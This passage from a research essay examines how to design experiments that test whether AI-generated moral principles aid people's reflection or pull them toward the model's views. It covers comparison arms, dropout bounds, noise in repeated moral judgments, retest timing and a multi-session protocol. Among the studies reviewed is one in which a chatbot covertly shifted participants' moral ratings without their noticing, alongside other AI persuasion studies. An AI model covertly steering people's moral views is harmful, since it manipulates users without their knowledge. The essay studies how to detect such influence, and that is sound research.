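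Few studies could afford all seven arms, and the last few arms would be hard to rank anyway. With 200 people per arm and a standard deviation of 12, the standard error of a difference between two arms is 1.2 points, larger than the gap between writing one's own principles and using the loop. Researchers who want to know whether the loop aids reflection should probably spend their money on a large arm where people write their own principles.

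### What thinking harder does to a judgment

Philosophers have studied unaided reflection because of a dispute about their own methods. Surveys have found that people's verdicts on thought experiments vary with irrelevant details, such as the order in which the cases are presented. Some philosophers reply that surveys collect hasty reactions, and that careful reflection would produce different and better verdicts.

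In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether reflection changes the verdicts. Their cases concerned knowledge and reference, for instance whether a justified true belief always counts as knowledge. They tried four ways of making people reflect: a forced delay before answering, a financial incentive, a request for reasons, and a task meant to make them think analytically. They also checked whether people who generally prefer careful thinking gave different answers. They summarised the results as "Nothing mattered." The five studies had more than 1,800 participants, so small samples are not an obvious explanation, but none of the cases was about ethics.

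*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested reflection on moral cases with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. The cases included runaway boxcars and choices between saving some lives for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Half the participants were asked to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to imagine different versions of the case or other ways of describing it. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Although these instructions came close to naming the biases under study, the order of the cases and the use of "saved" or "die" in the wording influenced these participants as much as the others.

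In *Fallible but improvable*, by contrast, people became more consistent with no model involved. Those participants returned to judgments they had already made, and they improved most when they saw both cases of a pair together. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had to imagine the alternatives for themselves before giving a first answer. If that explains the difference, showing people their own answers makes a much stronger comparison arm than telling them to think carefully.

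### Whether a few minutes of thought is a fair test

A defender of reflection can object that nobody in these experiments reflected very much. Someone who has to wait 15 seconds may not spend them thinking. Antti Kauppinen, one of the philosophers Kneer and colleagues respond to, thinks that finding out a person's considered judgment takes a dialogue, in which a questioner varies the examples, draws out implications and clears up misunderstandings.

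Kneer and colleagues call reflection "thin" if it requires only attention and effort, and "thick" if it must also meet conditions like Kauppinen's. They tested only the thin kind. They argue that the thicker the definition, the less likely it is that philosophers themselves usually reflect that way. They also object to definitions that make every experiment irrelevant by stipulation. Both replies are reasonable in a dispute about philosophical method, but they don't show that thick reflection would leave moral judgments unchanged.

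According to Daily Nous, Valerie Tiberius objects more specifically that much of the evidence against reflection concerns people analysing their reasons, and that the valuable kind of reflection fits a person's values and needs into a coherent whole. The feedback loop is supposed to encourage this valuable kind. A delay or a request for reasons does little to produce it, but the arm in which people write and test their own principles comes closer.

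A short pause for thought is a weak comparison for AI feedback. It may still be fair if researchers claim only that the feedback beats what most people would do in the same ten minutes. To claim that people reflect better with a model than they can alone, researchers need a comparison arm that has no model but offers good questions, written examples and perhaps a second session. If reflection requires a dialogue, the right comparison is a conversation with a thoughtful person.

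If people's ratings barely change after ten minutes of thinking alone but change a lot after ten minutes with a model, the model may have asked good questions or may have persuaded them. Researchers therefore still need to measure how far the model pulls ratings toward its own views.

### Experiments that include an unaided arm

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the best-matched arms in recent work. In the study, 1,173 Americans each read a neutral summary of one policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and rated their support for it. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities: talking with a chatbot that asked questions and was supposed to stay neutral, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. The written questions covered the participant's view, what they knew and what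 they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason.

On the seven-point scale, 17.4% of people changed their rating after the video, 23.0% after writing and 30.1% after the chatbot. The video's figure is about what one would expect from asking the same question twice, and it is more than half of the chatbot's. Writing accounts for another 5.6 percentage points, and the chatbot for 7.1 more. Without the writing group, the model's effect would have appeared to be 12.7 points.

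It is less clear what the extra 7.1 points consist of. After the exercise, participants discussed the policy in groups of three, and by the end the average total change was nearly the same in every arm (0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. However, the group discussion could have hidden some steering, and the size of a change doesn't show whether people moved toward the model's opinion. Li and colleagues also found no difference between arms in the direction of the change, which is somewhat better evidence, but they didn't compare participants' answers with the chatbot's.

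Unaided writing left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did ($d = 0.14$, $p = 0.041$), though this was one of many exploratory comparisons. Groups that had used the chatbot later had better discussions than groups in either other condition, with effect sizes of about 0.3, according to scores from a language model. The same model had run the reflective conversations, so its scores could have favoured a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues did check the scores against those of another model and, for 108 messages, against those of people.

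A trial that Alia Braley and colleagues registered in February 2025, shortly after it had begun, has an even wider choice of controls. The plan, Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, concerns whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. It has five arms:

- A model asks open questions about the participant's argument, in the manner of Socrates.
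- The participant writes a paragraph of four or five sentences supporting their view, with no AI.
- A model helps the participant to notice and calm their emotions about the topic.
- A model corrects the participant's grammar and spelling and doesn't comment on the argument.
- The participant waits two minutes for a page to load.

The grammar arm controls for the effect of using any AI, the emotion arm for the possibility that people simply calm down, and the waiting condition for the passage of time.

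*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, appears to give the results, since it describes the same platform, topic and AI arms. Its two experiments had 5,000 participants between them. In the first, people with extreme positions on the gun question moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction. The second extended the finding to abortion, handguns and voter identification, but it compared the Socratic model only with grammar correction, so it can't show that the model does better than reflective writing on those issues.

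Even the comparison with writing may overstate the model's benefit. An analysis of the conversations suggests that people moderated their positions because they considered other perspectives more, while the quality of their arguments didn't explain the change. Under the study plan, people in the writing arm were to support their own view, which would give them little reason to consider anyone else's. Asking them to describe the other side in writing might have worked as well as the model. When Li and colleagues included such a request, their chatbot still changed more ratings than writing did, but the advantage was modest.

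A shift toward more moderate views is also a doubtful measure of reflection. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, which describes CONSIDER, a prototype that confronts a user with a coherent opposing view on a divisive moral issue. They want users to understand their own values better, whether or not they move toward the middle. They argue that a person who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to an interlocutor who sounds authoritative. An equally tiring control task can rule out fatigue, and varying the source label can help measure deference.

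*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing a model with a human partner. In the study, 217 students discussed whom a self-driving car should protect. Some talked in groups of three, and others in pairs joined by a supportive or contrarian AI that posed as a person. Supportive AIs led to more claims with reasons and qualifications than all-human groups produced, but students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views. With about 30 groups in each arm, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on those choices.

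### A four-arm study with uneven dropout

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares a reflective model with other ways of offering AI help among 3,793 adults from Britain and the United States. The control arm had no model. In an optional arm, participants could ask a version of Google's Gemini for help, and in a required arm, they had to send it at least one message before answering each question. A reflective arm had the same requirement, but the model was instructed to ask questions and leave the answers to the participant.

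One task used two familiar dilemmas. Denise can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, and Frank can save five people by shoving a man off a bridge. Without a model, the share of people who approved was about 71 percentage points higher for diverting the train than for the shove. In the reflective arm, the gap was about 56 points. BIT suggests that the model made people notice how similar the cases are and so judge them more consistently.

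There are several reasons for doubt. BIT describes the gap as one between the same people's two answers, but its regression table records which dilemma came first, so the figures may compare different people. If so, they would be weak evidence about anyone's consistency. BIT also notes that a Kantian has grounds for treating the two acts differently, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more coherent judgments. The reflective arm also demanded much more of participants. The median participant took nearly 10 minutes in the reflective arm and about 6 in the control arm, and 65% of attentive participants finished the reflective arm, compared with 94% in the control arm.

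The required arm is a better comparison because it took the same time as the reflective arm, and 70% finished. Its gap was about 67 points, roughly 10 points larger than the reflective arm's. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of very roughly 3 to 18 points for that difference. Asking questions seems to have had an effect that giving answers didn't. But BIT had no arm in which people read the same questions on a printed page, so the experiment can't show that a model had to ask them.

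### DeliberationBench as an outside standard

All these experiments compare people who use a model with people who do something else in the same study. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead takes its standard from outside the study. It uses deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford, because it changes people's minds in a way most of us would accept. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again.

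The case for a standard of this kind is that counting changes of mind can't separate good influence from bad. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, written by the benchmark's creators, points out that a model rewarded for leaving opinions alone might prevent people from changing their minds even when they want to. With a procedural standard, researchers also don't have to decide which opinions are correct, only agree that deliberation is a legitimate way to reach them.

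Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the behaviour of chatbots. One was to give every adult $1,000 a month. 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to the model about travel.

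For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, and this association was statistically significant for both the general political questions ($p = 0.02$) and those about chatbots ($p = 0.01$). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel ($p = 0.46$ and $p = 0.26$). The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

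The polls reduced polarization, but the conversations did not. On the political questions, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the conversations. The rise was significant by itself, though not when compared with the travel group ($p = 0.07$). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

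They conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable, but caution that a model could lead people to similar opinions by a very different route. They also don't want developers to train models to match the benchmark, because a model might give someone a relevant fact that no one mentioned in the poll, and it would be wrong to penalise the resulting difference. Old polls go out of date, the experts who write briefing materials can't be perfectly neutral, and all the participants were American.

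The travel conversation also shows less than Hewitt and colleagues claim. They say that it rules out the effect of people thinking about the issue by themselves, but people who chat about holidays have no particular reason to think about tax. It is an unrelated task, like the second arm in the table above, so it rules out the effects of answering twice and of using a chatbot. It doesn't show whether ten minutes of private thought would have moved opinions in the same direction. The travel group was also only a third as large as the other, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

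Researchers could build a similar standard for moral cases. A separate group of people would rate the 40 cases, discuss them with one another and rate them again, and the researchers would compare the average changes with those in the feedback loop. If the loop lowered ratings of the manager's lie and discussion raised them, the researchers would have good reason to look more closely at what the model had written. If the changes matched, that would be limited reassurance, because it would suggest that the model raised considerations that people also raise with each other. It couldn't show that any individual's change came from their own commitments. Ana's own views might lead her, on reflection, away from where most people end up, and a benchmark based on averages would count that against the model that helped her get there.

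### Matching time, effort and dropout

An arm without a model is useful only if its participants work about as long and as hard as those in the other arms. The simplest method is a fixed timer, such as the seven-minute one Li and colleagues used. But some people finish the feedback loop in five minutes and others in fifteen, so a timer makes the loop less realistic. Researchers can instead let people in the loop take as long as they like, and give each person in the comparison arm the time that a randomly chosen person in the loop used. Adjusting for time in the analysis is not a good substitute, because the arm partly determines how long someone takes.

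Arms that take the same amount of time can still differ in effort. Rereading 40 ratings is easier than editing five principles, which is easier than writing them. Each arm should require the same number of responses and about the same amount of typing, and participants can rate how hard they worked. Some difference is unavoidable, because participants who get principles drafted by a model have more time to reconsider the cases than those who write their own. A user would count that extra time as a real benefit, but researchers who want to know where the gain comes from could add a version of the writing arm with more time.

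BIT's results show how much dropout can damage a comparison. People tend to leave when they must wait up to ten seconds for each reply and can't continue until they have sent a message. Those who stay may be more patient, and patient people may also be more consistent. Putting the first ratings and everything else the arms share before random assignment helps, because people who dislike long surveys can then leave before they are assigned to an arm. Every arm should have the same stated length, the same pay and similar pauses. Researchers should also invite people who abandon the exercise to give their final ratings.

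If the arms still lose different numbers of people, researchers can calculate how much this could matter with a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. It assumes that anyone who would finish the longer arm would also have finished the shorter one. Suppose 94% finish the comparison arm and 65% finish the loop. Then

$$\frac{0.94 - 0.65}{0.94} \approx 31\%$$

of those who finished the comparison arm would have quit the loop, but nobody knows which ones. The researchers remove the 31% with the largest gains and compare the arms, then put them back, remove the 31% with the smallest gains, and compare again. If gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, each removal shifts the comparison arm's average by about 6 points. An advantage of 3 points for the loop could then be anything from −3 to 9. If 90% had finished the loop, the range would be about 2 to 4. BIT applied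 a version of this method and found that, in the worst case, some of its results, including the one on the trolley problem, could shrink substantially or even reverse.

Finally, participants in the unaided arm may get help anyway, because anyone taking a survey online can open a chatbot in another window. BIT asked people whether they had used a search engine or other outside help, and the arms differed more on this than on any other characteristic it checked. Researchers can block pasting into text boxes and ask about outside help at the end, making clear that an honest answer won't affect anyone's pay. People who report using outside help should stay in the main analysis. If people in the unaided arm used a chatbot for much the same purpose as the loop, the arms become more alike, and the loop's advantage over unaided reflection will look smaller than it is.

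## Retesting after a delay

Ana could see the principle about decisions when she lowered her rating of the manager's lie. Two weeks later, with the principle off the screen, she might still rate the lie near 25, or she might be back at 60 without noticing. To find out which happens, researchers retest people after a delay, both on cases those people have already rated and on new ones. Researchers can also check whether people still remember and accept the principles.

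A delay makes some rival explanations for a change in someone's answers less likely. A participant who adjusted her answers to please the researchers has less reason to do so two weeks later, and may have forgotten what the principle said. But her answers may also change in that time for reasons unrelated to the experiment, so researchers first need to know how much moral judgments vary when nobody tries to influence them.

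### How much answers vary by themselves

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had people judge the same six dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save others, and participants answered from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, analysed the 241 people who completed all three rounds. Test-retest reliability averaged 0.67 between the first and second rounds and 0.74 between the second and third. In the first week, 48% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. In the second week, the figures were 43% and 12%.

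Most of this movement seems to have been temporary. If each rating were a settled opinion plus a fresh random error, an answer that moved one point in the first week would move back half a point, on average, in the second. If every change were a lasting change of mind, the answer wouldn't move back at all. Rehren estimated that answers moved back 0.39 points, much closer to half a point than to zero. At the end, only about 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them.

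Dilemmas about killing are designed to be hard, so Rehren expected judgments about them to be less stable than agreement with general moral statements, such as that people should help those who have helped them. He compared his results with earlier studies of two moral questionnaires, whose test-retest correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.87, and concluded that all these judgments were about equally stable. But the delays differed greatly. In one of the earlier studies, answers to individual statements still correlated at about 0.7 after two and a half years, roughly the same as the correlation for the dilemmas after a week. Agreement with general statements may therefore be more stable than judgments about dilemmas. If so, people could keep endorsing a principle for a long time while their judgments about cases fluctuate, and researchers need a separate noise estimate for each.

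Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices, three easy and three controversial, came up in every session. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on the easy choices, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Two of a person's answers to the same controversial choice, picked at random, would differ roughly a fifth of the time, because either could be the unusual one. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. Answers were less stable when the two patients had nearly equal claims by the person's own standards.

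Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of possible choices, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Because the fitting is imprecise, even an artificial participant that followed fixed rules perfectly would have reached only 89%. People probably differ more than the gap between 80% and 73% indicates, since the models of different people used data from all their sessions and so contained less noise. Still, the small gap suggests why principles induced from someone's ratings may fit them only slightly better than yoked principles do.

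*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. About half the participants, those with the steadiest answers, also tended to base their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these people were getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Judging repeatedly can itself lead people to use simpler rules, which is another reason to retest every arm.

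Researchers can't simply reuse the noise floor from these studies. Even among Rehren's six dilemmas, the share of people who reversed their verdict in the first week ranged from 6%, for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, to 20%, for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poison gas. The noise also limits how well principles can predict later verdicts. If 14% of verdicts reverse within a week without intervention, principles that fit all of today's verdicts would predict only about 86% of next week's.

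### When a changed answer means something

Test-retest reliability, $r$, can be converted into points on the rating scale. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the random error in one answer. If $SD$ is the standard deviation of different people's ratings of a case, then

$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1 - r}.$$

With $SD = 30$ and $r = 0.65$, the standard error is about 17.7 points. A change involves two answers, each with its own error, so its random part has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Noise alone will exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations, up or down, only 5% of the time. The threshold for reliable change is therefore

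$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 17.7 \approx 49 \text{ points}.$$

Ana's 35-point drop, from 60 to 25, is not a reliable change by this standard. Noise alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in six. She may still have changed her mind, but this one answer isn't enough to tell. Passing the threshold is also weak evidence when there are many answers. If 200 people each rate 40 cases twice, about 400 of the 8,000 changes will pass it by chance.

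Averages are much more informative than single ratings. If the errors are independent, the threshold for one person's average change over 20 cases is $49/\sqrt{20}$, or about 11 points. For the average change of 200 people on one case, it is about 3.5 points. The 11-point threshold is probably too low, because someone in a harsh mood may rate all 20 cases lower. A plain average can also hide real changes, since a principle may raise some ratings and lower others. Researchers should therefore average a directional measure, such as model pull or the gap between people assigned to opposite principles.

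Researchers should be careful with ratings that changed a lot during the feedback loop. If they select the ratings that moved 30 points and noise caused all the movement, those ratings will move back an average of 15 points by the retest. It will look as if people resisted the model once they were left alone.

### Why lasting change may not be the person's own

A person who still holds a judgment after two weeks may hold it because of the model. If people soon drop answers they gave out of politeness, a delayed retest can help identify the judgments they sincerely hold, but it can't show whether those judgments came from the model.

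*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the experiment in which a chatbot pushed people's ratings toward the middle of the scale, included a delayed retest. Young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They rated each act before and after a five-minute conversation, which was covertly persuasive for four of the acts and neutral for the other four. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 participants rated the acts again.

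When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later, though that comparison included only 26 people. The control ratings did not change significantly. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence.

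The standardised effect sizes increased over the two weeks, and the researchers say that the effect grew stronger. But the ratings right after the conversations and at follow-up did not differ significantly. For leniency, even the apparent growth disappears after subtracting the change in the control ratings, which leaves an extra drop of 0.47 points both immediately and two weeks later.

Regression to the mean also moves ratings toward the middle, which makes the persistence harder to judge. The paper's overall persuasion score counted movement toward the middle as positive after a persuasive conversation. After a neutral conversation, it counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so drift toward the middle would largely cancel out. The neutral control therefore couldn't correct that score for regression.

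A supplementary analysis does better by splitting the control acts according to their first rating. Five minutes later, neither the high nor the low ratings had changed significantly, perhaps because people remembered their answers. By the follow-up, the high ratings had fallen ($p = 0.005$). The researchers read this as evidence that persuasion lasted, since the persuaded ratings held steady while the control ratings regressed. But if the control ratings fell and the persuaded ones did not, the gap between them narrowed. The supplement doesn't include the direct comparison, which is between first and last ratings within each half of the scale.

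The immediate effect is fairly convincing, but the lasting one, though plausible, may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, people's judgments stayed shifted for two weeks in a direction set by the chatbot's instruction. That instruction also told the chatbot to make ratings better justified and more reflective, so some participants may have kept a new opinion because they had heard a good reason for it. Others may have simply absorbed the chatbot's emphasis, and retesting after a delay can't distinguish the two groups.

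### How long other AI conversations have had an effect

The best-known evidence of lasting change concerns facts rather than morals. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether a language model could use tailored evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The experiments involved 2,190 Americans, according to the university news item *Information ‘Debunker’ Chatbot Draws Attention* (MIT IDE, 2024). Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and Costello and colleagues report that the effect remained two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also declined.

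A control group matters here too because of regression to the mean. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a later experiment on the same kind of dialogue, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100 after the dialogue but by only 1.4 points in the control group, so regression can't account for most of the drop. A single tailored message with no conversation also lowered belief by about 10 points more than the control. A lasting correction to belief in a conspiracy theory is good news because evidence can settle, at least in principle, whether the theory is true. An equally lasting change in someone's view of whether the manager should have lied is harder to interpret, because no comparable evidence can settle that question.

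Other effects have faded considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a model that argued for a set position, and 36% to 42% of the immediate change remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports attitude ratings from 2,782 people who were contacted again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect was still detectable, but only 14% of it remained. The shift toward personal focus that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely disappeared by the next dilemma.

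Conversations meant to encourage reflection can also have lasting effects. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people. The gain in intellectual humility over the control group was 0.187 points both immediately and 14 days later, a moderate effect ($g = 0.41$, a measure close to Cohen's $d$).

| Study | What the AI did | Delay | Immediate effect that remained |
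|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Covertly pushed moral ratings | 2 weeks | About all, with doubts about regression |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Led a reflective dialogue | 2 weeks | About all |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Argued for a political position | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Argued against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Effect still present |
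| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Tried to persuade | 5–10 months | 14% |

Because these studies differ in topic and measure as well as delay, the table can't show how fast any one effect decays. It does show that the effects of covert persuasion and guided reflection can look equally durable after two weeks, so a retest at that point would not reveal which had taken place.

### What to look for at the retest

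The retest is more useful when researchers compare arms and measure several outcomes. One sign that feedback aided reflection is that people's new judgments are more stable than those of people who reflected without a model. Suppose that between the end of the first session and the retest, ratings move up or down by an average of 20 points in the unaided arm and 15 points in the feedback arm. The feedback may have helped people reach views they can reproduce. However, someone who has learned a simple rule from the model can reproduce its verdicts just as easily. Ratings near the ends of the scale also tend to vary less, so researchers should check that the feedback hasn't just made people's ratings more extreme.

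Transfer to new cases is stronger evidence that the feedback changed more than a few remembered answers. Two weeks after the loop, Ana might read a new case about a landlord who hides a planned sale from his tenants until after the holidays. If researchers had randomly assigned people to the principle about decisions or the one about health, they could compare how the two groups rate the landlord. A difference would show that the principles had carried over to a case nobody had discussed, but not whether they were the person's own or the model's, because an imported principle can transfer as well as one the person already held. To find that out, researchers have to check the original held-out ratings to see whether the principle fitted the person before they read it.

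People may also drift back toward their own baseline. Let $\bar{y}$ be an arm's average rating after the first session and $\bar{z}$ its average at the retest. The share of the loop's effect that remains is

$$\frac{\bar{z}_{\text{loop}} - \bar{z}_{\text{unaided}}}{\bar{y}_{\text{loop}} - \bar{y}_{\text{unaided}}}.$$

If ratings of the manager's lie average 40 after the loop and 56 after unaided reflection, but 50 and 54 at the retest, the difference has shrunk from 16 points to 4, and a quarter of the effect remains. This fraction is unstable when the immediate effect is small, so researchers should also report both differences.

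Drift back to the baseline often means that participants were deferring or being polite, but it can also mean that they forgot a good point. Reminding a random half of them of their principles after the main retest, then asking for their ratings again, would help a little in distinguishing these explanations. If the reminded participants' ratings return to where they were after the loop, forgetting is a likely explanation, although the reminder may renew the pressure to comply.

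The most worrying pattern is further drift toward the model's views. Someone who accepted a principle about autonomy during the session may later apply it to cases she had not yet reconsidered, and end up closer to the model's views than she was when the session ended. Her views could also shift this way by regressing toward common opinions that the model shares. Researchers can check for this by looking for the same shift in the unaided arm, and by assigning people to models that disagree with each other. If the two groups move further apart over the two weeks, each toward its own model, common opinion can't be the reason.

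Coherence and model pull may change at different rates, and this difference can be the most useful result of the retest. Suppose the loop at first produces 3 more points of coherence and 0.08 more pull than unaided reflection. If the coherence advantage is still 3 points at the retest but the extra pull has dropped to 0.02, people have kept the better fit between their judgments while moving back toward their own positions, which is hard to explain as importing the model's views. If the extra pull stays at 0.08 and the coherence advantage disappears, they have kept the model's opinions and lost the coherence that the principles added.

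### Choosing the interval and the cases

People may remember their answers if the interval is too short, while a very long one means that more of them drop out and more of the change comes from other experiences. *Brief chatbot interactions* cites an earlier finding that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days, so answers given the next morning could still reflect conformity rather than conviction. Two weeks is a reasonable main interval and allows comparison with several of the studies above. A second retest after two or three months would show whether the effect keeps fading. Giving different participants different delays is better than retesting everyone twice, because answers become steadier with repetition, as Rehren's third round suggests.

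Remembering earlier answers makes ratings look more reliable than they are. It can also make a change appear to last, as when Ana remembers writing 25 and writes it again. Rehren changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues switched the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their features. After the final ratings, researchers can ask participants to recall their earlier answers to a few cases and check whether the effect is smaller where they don't remember their answers.

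Parallel case sets avoid most of the problem. Researchers write two sets of cases on matching subjects and use a pilot study to check that the sets also match in average rating and reliability. Half the participants in each arm get set A in the first session and set B at the retest, and the other half get them in the reverse order, so any remaining difference between the sets cancels out. Researchers can't tell from new cases whether a participant has kept a particular answer, so the retest also needs some old ones. A retest of 40 cases might include 10 that were given to the extracting model, 10 held-out cases from the first session and 20 new ones.

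Participants should rate all the cases before they see any principle, because a reminder could restore an effect that had faded. Then they can write down, in their own words, any principles they remember or now use. Finally, they should see a list that mixes their own principles with controls, and say which they accept. If Ana can't recall the principle about decisions but still rates new lies in line with it, she is probably not just repeating what she read.

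Two weeks is also long enough for participants to ask a chatbot about the cases. In the three-wave study of dilemmas, nearly half the participants said they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them with others outside the sessions. Ordinary use of AI should be about equally common in every arm, but the feedback loop might make people more curious to ask a model about the cases. At the end of the retest, researchers should ask participants which AI systems they have used and whether they discussed any of the cases with them. Researchers shouldn't exclude people who did, since the loop may have prompted those conversations. If such conversations are much more common in one arm, a later drift toward the model's views may come partly from them.

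Dropout can be severe. Of the 1,410 participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions. Rehren's three-round study began with 461 people and ended with 241 after exclusions for inattention and missed sessions. At Rehren's rate, researchers would need to recruit about 380 people per arm to have 200 at the retest. People who return and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average, so a noise floor based on them is likely to be too low for everyone else.

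Equal dropout in every arm is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each arm. In the attitude studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, return rates didn't differ between people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. The researchers still reweighted the data and calculated how much selective dropout could have changed the results, and the AI's advantage remained. In a feedback experiment, researchers should also compare the immediate effects in people who returned with those in people who didn't. If people who disliked their principles don't return, the effect will look more durable than it is.

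## Assembling the experiment and reading its results

Researchers need to plan the order of the steps carefully because one step can interfere with another. If they tell Ana that a model wrote her principle, they can no longer find out whether she would have kept it for two weeks without knowing. If they ask her to write down principles before the second baseline, doing so may affect the ratings she then gives, which are supposed to show her earlier views.

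### The protocol

The full version takes three sessions:

1. In the first session, participants rate 40 cases, including some pairs of morally equivalent ones. Attention checks belong here, so that researchers can exclude careless people before anyone enters an arm.
2. Between sessions, the extracting models read 20 of the cases with each person's ratings and write five principles. They do this for every participant, including those who will never see the results.
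3. Three or four days later, participants rate the same cases again in a new order and state their confidence in each verdict.
4. A computer randomly assigns each person to an arm.
5. Participants see the principles for their arm, introduced in the same words everywhere, and endorse, edit or reject each one.
6. They see the verdicts that each principle contradicts, along with a few that it fits, and choose how to deal with each conflict.
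7. With the principles off the screen, they rate all 40 cases again, including the held-out ones, and then some new pairs of equivalent cases.
8. A random quarter of participants learn where their principles came from and what the model itself thinks of the cases.
9. Two weeks later, everyone rates old and new cases, and the researchers then debrief them.

The main delayed comparison leaves out the quarter who got the early disclosure. Because chance chose them, leaving them out doesn't bias the result.

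Writing principles for everyone before any treatment begins takes few resources and lets researchers measure how well a model can describe each participant. They can then check whether people the model describes well benefit more, which they couldn't do fairly with a measure taken after treatment.

The two baselines can prime people, meaning that the questions bring a topic to mind and change how people respond to what follows. Blackwell and colleagues note that some priming effects last for weeks, but also that measurements taken after a treatment may pick up its effects. The baselines have to come first because the feedback loop uses their ratings. Strictly, then, the results will apply only to people who have already judged the cases twice.

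The full version has eight arms. Six use principles from two extracting models whose judgments differ on many of the cases. For each model, one arm shows participants their own principles, one shows them yoked principles, and one shows them prior-only principles. In the seventh arm, participants write five principles themselves and check them against their ratings. In the eighth, they only judge the cases again.

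A smaller version uses one extracting model and four arms: own, yoked, prior-only and unaided (people write their own principles). Everyone learns the truth after the retest. This version can show whether the loop helps more than thinking alone, whether its benefit depends on the person's own ratings, and how far people move toward the model. It can't show whether they would have ended up elsewhere with a different model, which is the most direct sign that they are importing the model's views. Without an arm in which people only repeat their judgments, it also can't separate the effects of reflection and repetition in the unaided arm. All participants see the same source label and conflict screen, so researchers can't measure the effect of the label or of pressure to look consistent.

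### What each explanation predicts

The table below gives the result to expect if a single explanation accounted for the whole gain in coherence. Fit is how well the accepted principles predict the original held-out ratings, and faithfulness is how many firmly held verdicts people keep. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches the one for reflective aid, so the measure can't distinguish the two explanations.

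| Explanation | Held-out fit | Faithfulness | Model pull beyond the unaided arm | Own-minus-yoked gain in coherence | Gain after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective aid | High | High | Near 0 | Above 0 | Mostly remains |
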